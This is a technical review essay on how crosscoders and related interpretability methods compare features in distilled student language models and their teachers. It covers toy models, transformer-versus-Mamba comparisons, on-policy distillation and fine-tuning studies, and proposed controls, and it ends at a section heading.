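A student can have all the information a concept depends on without having a direction for it. Suppose one student direction marks French text and another marks questions, and each is present on half of all texts, independently of the other. The teacher has a feature for texts that are French or questions but not both. This feature is uncorrelated with every linear combination of the student's two directions, so its best decoder direction in the student has length zero. A small nonlinear network could still compute the feature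 perfectly from the student's activations.

The information can also be spread over many parts of a student, none of which corresponds to the teacher's concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies this with student-teacher toy models. The teacher is a single frozen feed-forward network with 10,240 neurons, taken from layer 17 of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The students have the same design and as many neurons or fewer, and learn to reproduce the teacher's output on about 330 million tokens of educational web text. Student and teacher receive the same input and write to the same 2,560 coordinates, so their weights are directly comparable and a difference in depth can't explain a mismatch.

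A teacher neuron counts as recovered if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single student neuron. The table compares the share of teacher neurons recovered with the highest share possible if each student neuron copied one teacher neuron.

| Neurons in the student | Most it could copy | Recovered | How well activation energy predicts recovery (AUC) |
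|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 100% | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 50% | 28.2% | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 25% | 6.3% | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 12.5% | 0.9% | 0.94 |

Even a student as large as its teacher missed more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons, and with a stricter threshold of 0.9 it recovered only 52.2%. The smaller students recovered far fewer neurons than they could have by copying the teacher's, so they aren't simply subsets of the teacher. The neurons they recovered were mostly those with high activation energy (average squared activation). The last column shows how well energy predicts which neurons a student recovers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

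Reconstruction suffered much less than neuron recovery. The smallest student recovered only about 90 of the teacher's 10,240 neurons, yet it left just 15.2% of the variance in the teacher's output unexplained. The largest student left 2.3% unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that small students approximate many teacher neurons in superposition.

To test this, they measured the student's output along each teacher neuron's output direction. They averaged it over tokens on which the neuron is among the teacher's 32 most active, and separately over all other tokens, then expressed the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. They counted the neuron as represented if the student's gap was at least 70% of the teacher's. In the student with 2,560 neurons, 7% of teacher neurons were represented without any matching student neuron, compared with 9% that had a match under a looser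 criterion.

The measure is not very selective, as they acknowledge. When they predicted the teacher neurons' activations from the student's neurons by regression, the median variance explained was 62% for neurons that were represented but not matched, 53% for neurons of similar energy that were neither, and 86% for matched neurons.

In one example of such a representation, teacher neuron 4300 fires on the opening bracket of an aside. The student neuron with the most similar trigger fires on brackets before citations, but it pushes the output the wrong way along neuron 4300's direction. The student makes up for this with neurons for dashes, commas and digits. The dash neuron alone would be enough to reproduce the gap. It isn't closely aligned with neuron 4300's direction, but it pushes the output the right way along several teacher neurons' directions in similar contexts.

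A crosscoder trained on the outputs of these two toy models would probably find mostly shared features, since the outputs are so similar. If it were trained on the neurons' activations instead, it might find many teacher-specific features. Both results would be correct, because the student reproduces most of the teacher's output by a different computation.

The toy models can't show how many features a real student lacks, because neurons differ from dictionary features and ordinary distillation, which matches only final outputs, constrains the student's internal computation less than the toy task did.

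### How a feature can look shared when it isn't

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error, because a decoder direction is a regression coefficient. Take a feature with a fixed code $z$ and leave the other features aside. Model B's decoder direction $d$ minimises $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_B - z\,d\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\,(h_B - z\,d)\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,h_B]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}.$$

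The formula measures how well the feature predicts model B's activation. It doesn't require model B to have the same concept.

Suppose model A represents that a passage describes a chess game. Model B has no such concept, but it does represent that a passage contains chess notation. The notation accompanies model A's concept on 60% of its tokens and is rare elsewhere. Let both concepts have strength 1 when present, with unit directions $u$ in model A and $v$ in model B. The feature has $z = 1$ on tokens about chess games and 0 on all others, so

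$$d_A = u, \qquad d_B = \frac{P(\text{game and notation})}{P(\text{game})}\,v = 0.6\,v.$$

The relative decoder norm is $1/(1+0.6) = 0.625$. This is nearer to shared (0.5) than to exclusive (1).

The example depends on model B's concept being rare elsewhere. If it were present on half of all tokens, subtracting model B's average activation would leave a direction of size only about $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The dictionary must also lack a separate feature for notation, because the regression applies only to what the other features leave unexplained. Both conditions are plausible for rare concepts in a dictionary that is too small to represent everything in the two models.

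BatchTopK doesn't discourage this error, because a feature counts only once towards the limit on active features, however many models it writes to. On the tokens where the feature fires, writing $0.6\,v$ to model B removes 60% of the squared error that the notation would otherwise cause.

A much weaker association is enough to stop a feature from counting as exclusive. With a cut-off of 0.8, a companion active on just over 25% of the feature's tokens would disqualify it, and with a cut-off of 0.95, a companion active on just over 5% would.

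The companion can also be an earlier stage of the same computation. In the example of the late concept, block 14 of the student may already contain some of the information that block 17 uses to compute the concept. The feature would then get a student direction of intermediate length, so a score around 0.6 could mean that the student represents the concept weakly, represents a different concept that often occurs with it, or has only partly computed it by block 14.

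False matches like these are one way a standard crosscoder could make separately trained models appear to have more in common than they do, as Chaudhari and colleagues suspected.

Looking at single tokens instead of the average can reveal a false match. A student that has the concept at 60% of the teacher's strength should have a value of about 0.6 along its decoder direction whenever the feature fires. A student that has only the companion has a value of 1 on 60% of those tokens and 0 on the rest. Both students have the same average, and therefore the same decoder length, but their values are distributed differently. Reading the tokens where the value is 0 can then show what the second student lacks.

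### A transformer against a state-space model

Layers might correspond even less if two models organise their computation differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24. Each Mamba layer keeps a running state and updates it at every token, instead of attending to earlier tokens. Both models have a width of 768, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of text.

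Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of a crosscoder, training one with 24,576 features after every layer of Pythia and Mamba. They recorded the features' strengths on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose strength correlated most with its own, so they didn't have to pair layers.

| What each Pythia feature was compared with | Average best correlation |
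|---|---|
| Second autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoders with the same sparsity | About 0.2 or lower |

The controls matter more here than the 0.681, because they separate the effect of architecture from the other causes of the gap between 0.681 and 1. Retraining the autoencoders on the same model lowers the average from 1 to 0.806, and using a second Pythia model lowers it by another 0.081. Changing from a transformer to a state-space model lowers it by only 0.044 more.

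The matches also followed relative depth. A feature from layer $l$ of Pythia usually had its best match near layer $2l$ of Mamba. A feature for the phrase "more or less", for instance, was in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. There were exceptions among the looser matches. A Pythia feature for particular kinds of intellectual works, in layer 7, matched best with a feature in layer 19 of Mamba, where relative depth would predict layer 14. So this difference in architecture doesn't by itself destroy the correspondence between layers, at least in models this small. (Wang and colleagues also report tests on 2.8-billion-parameter models.)

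Wang and colleagues could not identify a single feature that only one architecture had. The best matches were simple features, many of which fire on a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. A low correlation could therefore mean that a concept is missing from one model or that it is only loosely matched. They warn that crosscoders may likewise report one concept as two model-specific features.

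The models did differ in where they store information. When a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, both models tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B, and another uses it when A reappears. In Mamba, layer 17 combines A and B at the token after B and writes the result into its running state. Wang and colleagues call this the Off-by-One motif.

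This suggests a mismatch that pairing layers can't fix. A crosscoder for the two models would normally read their residual streams at the same token. It could find a feature for "the previous token was A" at B's position in the transformer but nothing equivalent in Mamba, which stores the information at another position and in a state outside the residual stream. Shifting one model's activations by a token would test for the difference in position. The crosscoder would also have to read Mamba's running state to find information stored there.

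### Telling the cases apart

For an apparently teacher-specific feature, the cases make different predictions about layers outside the original pair.

| Check | The student computes it at another depth | The student compresses several teacher layers | The student has no direction for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the feature's strength linearly from every student layer | Works at some other layer | Works at a layer that also has features from other teacher layers, or only inside a block | Works at no layer |
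| Keep the student's layer and vary the teacher's | Teacher-specific or not found | Different features become shared at different teacher layers | Teacher-specific or not found |
| Train a crosscoder on several layers of each model | Decoder lengths peak at different relative depths | Features from several teacher layers peak at one student layer | Decoder lengths stay near zero in the student |

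Some studies of how to choose layers tested every pair, but they compared whole layers and didn't train crosscoders. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map for every pair of layers in two Qwen models, because they wanted models that had been trained independently. Wolfram and Schein scored every pair by shared neighbours. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders for their distilled students, but only at one middle layer pair and with one random seed. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on many layers of several models, but those models weren't a student and its teacher.

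#### A linear map as a baseline

A linear map from the student's activations to the teacher's can show whether the crosscoder is at fault. If the map predicts a feature's strength well at the same layer where the crosscoder classified the feature as teacher-specific, the student has the information and the crosscoder failed to match it to the teacher's feature. If linear prediction fails at every student layer but a small nonlinear network succeeds, the student may have the information needed to compute the concept without representing the concept as a direction. But a powerful enough network can compute a concept that the student never computes, so the same network should also be tested on the student's first layer. If it does equally well there, its success on later layers is little evidence about what those layers compute.

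Jiralerspong and Bricken used such a map to check exclusive features by steering. *SharedSAE* compared a map of this kind with a sparse code for four language models of different families. The code computed from one model explained 75% of another model's variance on average, and it beat the best linear map (with a constant added) for all twelve ordered pairs of models. But the comparison favours the sparse code, because the method selected the active features using all four models together and rescaled each code to the size of the target model's code, which put some information about the target into the prediction.

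The same experiments show that poor reconstruction doesn't prove that models have little in common. An ordinary crosscoder trained on these four models explained 57% of their variance on average, but only 23% of Gemma's. *SharedSAE* explained 80% of the variance in the same models with one shared dictionary.

#### Shuffled tokens

Pairing each student activation with the teacher's activation on a different, randomly chosen token shows how much sharing the training procedure produces by itself. If the activations are centred, a feature of one model then predicts nothing about the other, so nearly all features should come out as exclusive, and any that still look shared are artefacts.

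A more demanding version swaps teacher activations only between occurrences of the same token. It would pair the student's activation on "bank" with the teacher's activation on "bank" in a different text. Features would still look shared only if they depend on the current word and not on its context. The best matches between Pythia and Mamba were often single-word features, so this test would show how much of an apparent overlap involves more than individual words.

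Models that have learned little may still show some similarity. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared a transformer with two kinds of recurrent network on synthetic tasks and found moderate similarity even when all the models performed near chance. The structure of the data can produce this similarity even if the models haven't learned a common solution.

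Yu and colleagues shuffled the identities of features as a control when they transferred a change from one student to another, but they left the pairing of tokens alone. No published crosscoder for a student and its teacher seems to have used shuffled tokens as a control. Shuffling tokens also would not reveal the problem in the chess example, because the two concepts really do occur together.

#### Two seeds of one architecture

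Comparing two models of the same size and architecture, trained from different random seeds, shows how many features look model-specific even though neither differs. If the number is as high as for the student and teacher, the student-teacher count isn't evidence that the larger model has concepts the smaller one lacks. Wang and colleagues ran this control with separate autoencoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained their crosscoders with new seeds, but this doesn't replace the control because the two language models stayed the same.

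The two kinds of seed need separate controls because dictionary training varies so much from seed to seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward network, on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of about 32,000 features, only 9,800 had a close match in a run with another seed. With a million features, only 22,000 did. So if a teacher feature has no counterpart in a single crosscoder run, the crosscoder should be trained again on the same activations with another seed before concluding anything about the student.

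For a distilled pair, the control needs students pretrained separately from different seeds. Distilling the same initial student twice would probably give two nearly identical models and make the normal variation look too small. Separate pretraining runs are affordable for models the size of Pythia-160M but expensive for the 1.5-billion-parameter students that people actually distil.

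## What crosscoders show about distilled students and larger teachers

Yu and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have trained crosscoders on students together with their larger teachers. They concluded in September 2026 that on-policy distillation gives a student no new features and only changes how it uses the features it already shares with the teacher. Two other groups compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that training on a stronger model's solutions does add features. Whether distillation adds features is still an open question, because the groups used different training data and different crosscoders, and the students of the larger teachers learned little.

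### On-policy distillation step by step

A student trained only on its teacher's text is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation trains it on text it generates itself instead. Yu and colleagues run each training step as follows.

1. The student writes four solutions to each of 64 mathematics problems.
2. The teacher reads the solutions and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
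3. An update to the student's weights moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $q(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is then $0.6\log 2 + 0.4\log(0.4/0.7) \approx 0.19$, and it would be 0 if the two agreed. The student gets no reward for a correct answer. One pass through the problems takes 279 steps, in which the student writes about 71,000 solutions.

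To save computation, the sum covers only the student's 16 most probable tokens. A continuation with very low probability under the student rarely appears in its solutions and has almost no weight in the loss. The method therefore mostly adjusts the probabilities of continuations that the student already produces at least occasionally, which is a reason to expect fewer new features than from training on the teacher's own solutions.

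### Three teachers for the same student

The student in the main experiments is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, is the same model after further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a larger model that DeepSeek produced in the same way as the student, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is both larger and further trained. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem.

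| Teacher | Width | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,536 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 3,584 | 41.6% | 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 41.6% | 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% |

For each teacher, Yu and colleagues trained one crosscoder on block 14 of the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features, with about 50 active per token.

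A model dominates a feature if it accounts for more than half of the feature's width-corrected decoder length. The firing rates come from the swap readout, which puts one version of the student into both student slots.

| | JustRL teacher | Skywork teacher | R1-7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that the distilled student dominates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features that the teacher dominates | 0 | 42 | 30 |
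| Student's share of those features, before and after | – | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| Frequently used features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Active features that changed on an average token | 12% | 8% | 8% |

The distilled student's share of the 7B teachers' own features stayed at 0.19, and no single feature's share moved by more than 0.015. The student's share would have risen if distillation had passed those features on to it. Every feature that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other. Distillation changed which of the existing features fired on a given token. A 12% change means that it replaced about three of the 50 active features with three others.

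### Where the student's features changed most

With the JustRL teacher, the features whose firing rates changed most were often those for words that steer reasoning, such as "Wait", "Hmm", "maybe" and "So", which Yu and colleagues call decision tokens. Features that respond most strongly to these tokens make up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that changed most. The JustRL teacher has the same width as the student, so its own firing rates are available for comparison.

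| Feature | Firings before | Firings after | Firings in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 4,085 | 2,644 | 2,713 |
| "So" and "Therefore" | 26,007 | 17,033 | 16,532 |
| Another for "So" and "Therefore" | 16,726 | 22,360 | 22,928 |
| "maybe" and "perhaps" | 16,556 | 23,576 | 25,191 |

The distilled student ended up close to its teacher on all four. The two features for "So" and "Therefore" moved in opposite directions, so these labels describe the features only roughly. The "Wait" feature fires almost entirely on decision tokens in reasoning text, but only 18% of firings for the first "So" feature and the "maybe" feature fall on decision tokens, and the rest fall mostly on the surrounding text.

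The location of these changes makes sense because the teacher's signal is strongest at the same words. At those words, the KL divergence between the student and the JustRL teacher was 3.0 to 3.6 times its average, compared with 2.1 to 2.8 times for Skywork and 1.5 to 1.7 times for R1-7B. The feature changes were also most concentrated there under JustRL, followed by Skywork and then R1-7B. Decision-token features made up 4% of the 50 most-changed features under Skywork and none under R1-7B.

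All the firing rates come from fixed text that the students didn't generate. The comparison is fair because both versions process the same text. But when a student generates its own solution, a small change at a decision token can change the steps that follow, and the active features might then differ much more than they do on the fixed text.

### A student and teacher of different depth

Yu and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO, which has 36 layers, into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28. Here, before on-policy distillation, they added a warm-up, about two epochs of ordinary training on 704 correct solutions selected from the teacher's samples. The updates used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

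| Qwen3-1.7B student | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.7% | – |
| After the warm-up alone | 18.9% | 35% |
| After on-policy distillation alone | 17.6% | 30% |
| After both | 22.0% | 46% |
| (Teacher) | 36.3% | – |

These figures come from only eight attempts at each of 100 problems. Still, 704 worked solutions helped about as much as the 71,000 that the student generated itself. Part of this gain could come from learning the expected format, since responses that were truncated or had no gradable answer counted as wrong.

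The warm-up doesn't appear to give the student features that on-policy distillation can't. In a crosscoder for the student before and after the warm-up, every feature had nearly equal decoder lengths in both versions. In crosscoders for the student and the teacher, the number of features with more than 80% of their decoder length in the teacher was 24 before the warm-up and 25 after it.

#### How the warm-up changed existing features

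The warm-up did change how often features fired, partly in the same way as on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues measured the log change in firing rate of 8,524 frequent features after the warm-up ($s$) and after distillation ($o$). Fitting $s \approx \beta\,o$ gave a slope of $\beta = 0.46$, so the warm-up shifted firing rates about half as far along distillation's direction as distillation did. Randomly rotating the warm-up's effect on the activations gave a slope of −0.03.

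The two lists use the same baseline measurements, so errors in the baseline would shift both changes in the same direction. The slope was still 0.39 when each change was measured on separate text, which avoids this problem.

More than half of the warm-up's change was unrelated to the direction of distillation's change, even excluding one extreme feature for a garbled character. This part mostly remained after the later distillation. It included changes in features for the boundary between conversation turns, mathematical notation and reasoning style. For instance, a feature for the end of the user's turn fired 20% more often after the warm-up but 2% less often after distillation alone.

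#### Transferring the change to another student

To test whether these changes matter for accuracy, Yu and colleagues imposed them on the student that had skipped the warm-up.

1. At every new token, run the student from before the warm-up, the student from after it, and the teacher on the text so far.
2. Encode both versions of the student with the swap readout and subtract one code from the other.
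3. Turn the difference into a vector with the student's decoder.
4. Add this vector to the residual stream of the directly distilled student at block 14, and let its later layers run as usual.

They also subtracted the vector from the student that had gone through both stages. As a control, they shuffled the features in step 2, which paired each change with the wrong decoder direction.

| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's change added or removed | Shuffled change added or removed |
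|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled directly (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Distilled after the warm-up (change removed) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

As expected, the real change raised accuracy in one case and lowered it in the other, by 2.7 points each time. Both 95% intervals exclude zero but are wide, at 0.5 to 6.0 points for the gain and 0.4 to 5.3 for the loss. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the three problem sets, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on one of the remaining sets and fell by 0.4 on the other.

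This is the best causal evidence in the study, but it doesn't establish that the warm-up adds no features. The warmed-up student runs in parallel and supplies a new vector at every token, so the other student receives the results of its computation. The experiment shows that the part of those results the dictionary can express is useful. Adding only the part the dictionary fails to rebuild would show whether that part is useful too. The shuffled vector was also somewhat smaller than the real one, at 4.5% of the residual stream's length against 6.2%.

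### Does on-policy distillation really add no features?

The conclusion depends most on the larger teachers, but the student learned least from them. With the R1-7B teacher, the student closed only 9% of the gap, and its next-token probabilities barely changed. Their average KL divergence from its original predictions was 0.008, compared with 0.085 under JustRL. Because the student changed so little, this result is weak evidence about what successful distillation would do.

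Distillation worked well with the JustRL teacher. But that teacher is a further-trained copy of the student and dominates no features, so the student had no teacher-specific features to learn. None of the three settings combines successful distillation with a teacher that has features the student lacks.

The poor result with R1-7B probably isn't an accident of the training run. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distilled the same 1.5B student from a teacher with the same training recipe and from one with further training. The teacher with the same recipe didn't help even when it could solve every training problem, while the further-trained teacher helped even when it could solve none. So the student seems to learn something other than correct answers, such as when to check a step or try another approach. This fits the idea that distillation changes how the student uses existing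 features, but it doesn't rule out new features.

The features that the 7B teachers dominate are also a poor test of what a student might learn from mathematics problems. Yu and colleagues' examples include features for film and play titles, religious texts, dates of web posts and place names, which a student would hardly learn from practice on competition mathematics. One example, a feature for spaces and symbols in formulas, is closer to the training task.

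These features aren't really missing from the student either. Each of the student's two versions has an average share of 0.19, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher. The student's decoder direction is therefore about 31% as long as the teacher's, which is too long for the feature to count as the teacher's alone under most published cut-offs.

#### What the measurements could miss

The count of features that the distilled student dominates would be zero even if it had learned features from its teacher. Suppose the original student lacks a feature that the distilled student has as strongly as the teacher. The shares are then 0 for the original student and 0.5 each for the distilled student and the teacher, so the distilled student doesn't exceed the threshold of 0.5.

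The test for features that start to fire has a similar weakness, because the swap readout leaves the teacher's contribution in place. If that contribution alone makes a feature fire, the readout won't change when the student acquires it. The overall distribution of decoder shares is better evidence. It was the same for the student before and after distillation, and a sizeable group of acquired features would have changed it.

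That evidence covers only features that entered the dictionary. The crosscoders reconstructed about 82% of the variance in the students' activations, but only 77% for the Skywork teacher and 76% for R1-7B. A rare feature may account for only a ten-thousandth of a layer's variance, so the missing 23% for the Skywork teacher could contain more than 2,000 such features. Much of this missing variance may be noise or imperfect reconstruction of features already in the dictionary, but it is far more than 42 features could account for.

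The method also favours shared features, so it could easily miss a feature that only one version of the student has. This is less of a problem for a feature the student learned from its teacher, because that feature helps reconstruct the activations of two of the three models. The problem applies fully to the two-model crosscoder that compares the student before and after the warm-up.

Finally, each crosscoder used one random seed and read only one middle layer of each model, so it would have missed a feature that formed in a later block. The claim about firing rates also covers only the roughly 15,000 features, less than half of the dictionary, that fired at least 100 times in the two versions of the student combined, so it leaves out rare features.

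On this evidence, on-policy distillation changed these students very little at the middle layer, and the changes the crosscoders could detect were in how the students used shared features. A stronger test would use a larger teacher and a student that closes most of the gap to it, reserve some features for each model, and read several layers.

### Distilled models compared with their own base models

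The 1.5B student had already gone through one distillation before these experiments. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) studied that earlier stage by training crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, each paired with the Qwen model DeepSeek had started from. The models in each pair had the same width and depth, and they did not include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

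Most features were shared, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially as they became more specific to either model. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. The average feature leaned most towards the distilled model in the 14B pair, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But they describe no rescaling of activations, so the distilled 14B model might instead have had larger activations, which would make all its decoder vectors longer.

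To test whether the reasoning features affect the models, they removed features that often fire on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "However" and that have longer decoder directions in the distilled model. The scores of these words dropped markedly in the distilled model and stayed about the same in the base model. Some difference follows from how the features were selected, since removing a feature takes away more from the model in which its direction is longer.

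Steering gives clearer evidence. Adding one feature's direction made the distilled model deliberate at great length over 5 − 1, bringing up coins, apples and number lines. Adding another made it solve a number sequence in a few lines instead of repeatedly doubting its answer. Some features specific to the base model also fired in reasoning text, but steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark suggest these features represent the word "wait" rather than the act of reconsidering.

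*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also applied a crosscoder to a reasoning-tuned model and its base. Many features that only the tuned model used strongly affected the probability of "wait", and more of them lowered it than raised it. Steering with several features either lengthened the reasoning or ended it.

These findings needn't conflict with those of Yu and colleagues. The earlier distillation may have given the 1.5B student features for doubting and checking, and on-policy distillation may then have changed how often the student uses them. Two of the features that changed most under JustRL were for "Wait".

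### Supervised fine-tuning that seems to add features

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B themselves, instead of using ready-made models, so that they could control the training data. They trained each model in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned from correct worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, which is a form of distillation. In reinforcement learning, each model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct final answers.

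In crosscoders that paired the supervised model with the base model, many features had more than 80% of their decoder length in the supervised model, and some had nearly all of it there. Others had nearly all of it in the base model, as if fine-tuning had removed them. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast.

The models' accuracy is consistent with this. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.0% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on a test of common sense from 77.6% to 30.1%. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 71.4% on MATH500 and 76.1% on the common sense test.

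Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five points during training. The 50 features most specific to the supervised model stayed much the same from early on, while those most specific to the reinforcement learning model kept changing. This comparison needs some caution because, as they warn, a feature's number in one crosscoder needn't refer to the same feature in another.

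One of their results resembles the reweighting that Yu and colleagues describe. They collected general-knowledge questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on every test. When they strengthened these features in the base model, it answered 12% to 56% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the test. They conclude that the base model had the knowledge but didn't use it. However, the base model had failed all of these questions, so any disturbance could only raise its score, and random guessing would get about a quarter right on questions with four options. Strengthening randomly chosen features would be a useful control.

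#### Why the results differ

Both groups trained base models on a stronger model's solutions and compared the trained models with the originals. One group found many new features and the other found none, but their experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Warm-up (Yu and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B |
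| Model that wrote the solutions | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | Qwen3-32B |
| Training solutions | 704, about two passes | Up to 47,000, one pass |
| Weights trained | Small added matrices (LoRA) | All |
| Crosscoder's sparsity rule | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
| Features specific to the trained model | None | Many |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the source of the solutions. Their warm-up used text from the same teacher that later guides the distillation, while the other experiment used solutions from a separate, stronger model. They limit their conclusion to warm-ups on the same teacher's text. The amount of training seems at least as important. The supervised models saw up to 34 times as many solutions as the warm-up student, and all their weights could change. LoRA restricted the change in each of the student's weight matrices to 32 independent directions.

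The crosscoders could also account for part of the difference, because an L1 penalty shortens decoder directions and can make a shared feature look specific to one model. For example, a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened can look new. If its decoder directions have true lengths of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model, and the penalty shortens each by 0.3, the fine-tuned model's share of the total length rises from 0.71 to 0.88.

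The penalty can't be the only explanation, because Shi and colleagues used the same one for reinforcement learning and found few specific features. But it does exaggerate existing differences. If a feature's length had changed only from 0.4 to 0.45, the penalty would raise its share from 0.53 to 0.60, still far from 0.8. Supervised fine-tuning probably did change the models more than reinforcement learning did, but the number of apparently new features may be too high.

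Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on Shi and colleagues' models would separate the penalty's effect from the data's. If the model-specific features remained, repeating the warm-up experiment while training all weights on 47,000 solutions could show whether they were absent from the original warm-up because it involved too little training.

### Students and teachers compared by other methods

No published crosscoder seems to cover a pruned student, a student trained from scratch, or the pair of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Jiralerspong and Bricken included a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but compared it with GPT-OSS-20B rather than with its teacher. Other methods give some idea of what crosscoders might find.

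#### A student with half the layers

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, which has six. The student started from a copy of every other layer of its teacher, so both models have a width of 768 and roughly corresponding coordinates. This let the researchers run GPT-2's sparse autoencoders on both models and correlate each feature's strengths between them.

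Pairing layers by number gave average correlations of 0.34 at layer 0, 0.17 at layer 3 and 0.09 at layer 5. Pairing by relative depth gave about 0.53 for middle and late layers, but close to zero for the earliest pair, layer 1 of GPT-2 and layer 0 of DistilGPT-2. A mismatch of one layer near the start seems to lower the correlation a lot. The autoencoders can't detect features that only the student has, whereas a crosscoder could.

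The paper then tested two abilities that earlier work had traced to specific attention heads in GPT-2. One is completing a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to" with the name that appeared only once. GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, well below chance. No head in DistilGPT-2 performed the function of the GPT-2 heads that pick out the right name.

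The other ability is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 did this in 87.3% of cases, against 94.0% for GPT-2. In the teacher, the head that handles the comparison is in layer 9, and a head in layer 4 of the student had almost the same attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945. Layers are numbered from 0, so these are the tenth of twelve layers and the fifth of six, which is the same relative depth.

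Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a computation survives if it fits into the student's smaller number of layers. This is only a guess based on one success and one failure, but it agrees with the expectation that a shallow student may lack some of its teacher's intermediate steps. A crosscoder trained on all layers of both models could test it directly. Training it would take little compute, since the layers have only 13,824 coordinates in total.

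#### Narrower students

Width could limit a student in another way, by leaving too little room for the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate that a student of width $d$ can represent at most $d\,g$ features, with

$$g = \frac{1}{p\,\ln(1/p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given feature is active on a token. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model of width 1,024. At layer 12 about 28,700 features were in use, 218 of them active on an average token. This gives $p \approx 0.0076$ and $g \approx 27$, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to hold them all. A student of width 128 would have to drop some 25,000.

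They then distilled the model into five students with the same depth and widths from 128 to 1,024. The final loss fell from 1.32 to 0.59 as width increased, in the order the theory predicts. The widest student was as wide as its teacher but still had some loss, so width explains only part of the gap. Simple classifiers could still read six broad concepts, such as French text or legal text, from the 128-wide student almost as well as from the teacher. The researchers infer that narrow students lose thousands of fine details rather than whole concepts, though they didn't check individual features.

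The critical width depends heavily on how one trains the autoencoder. With $F$ features, of which $L$ are active per token, $p = L/F$, and the formula simplifies to

$$d^* = \frac{F}{g} = L\,\ln\frac{F}{L}.$$

For $L = 218$ this gives the 1,065 above. With 50 active features it would give only about 320, and the researcher largely controls the number of active features through the sparsity penalty. By the same formula, a width of about 324 would be enough for the whole dictionary of Yu and colleagues, so the theory gives no reason to think that their 1,536-wide student lacked room for any feature in it.

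#### Distilled students against undistilled ones

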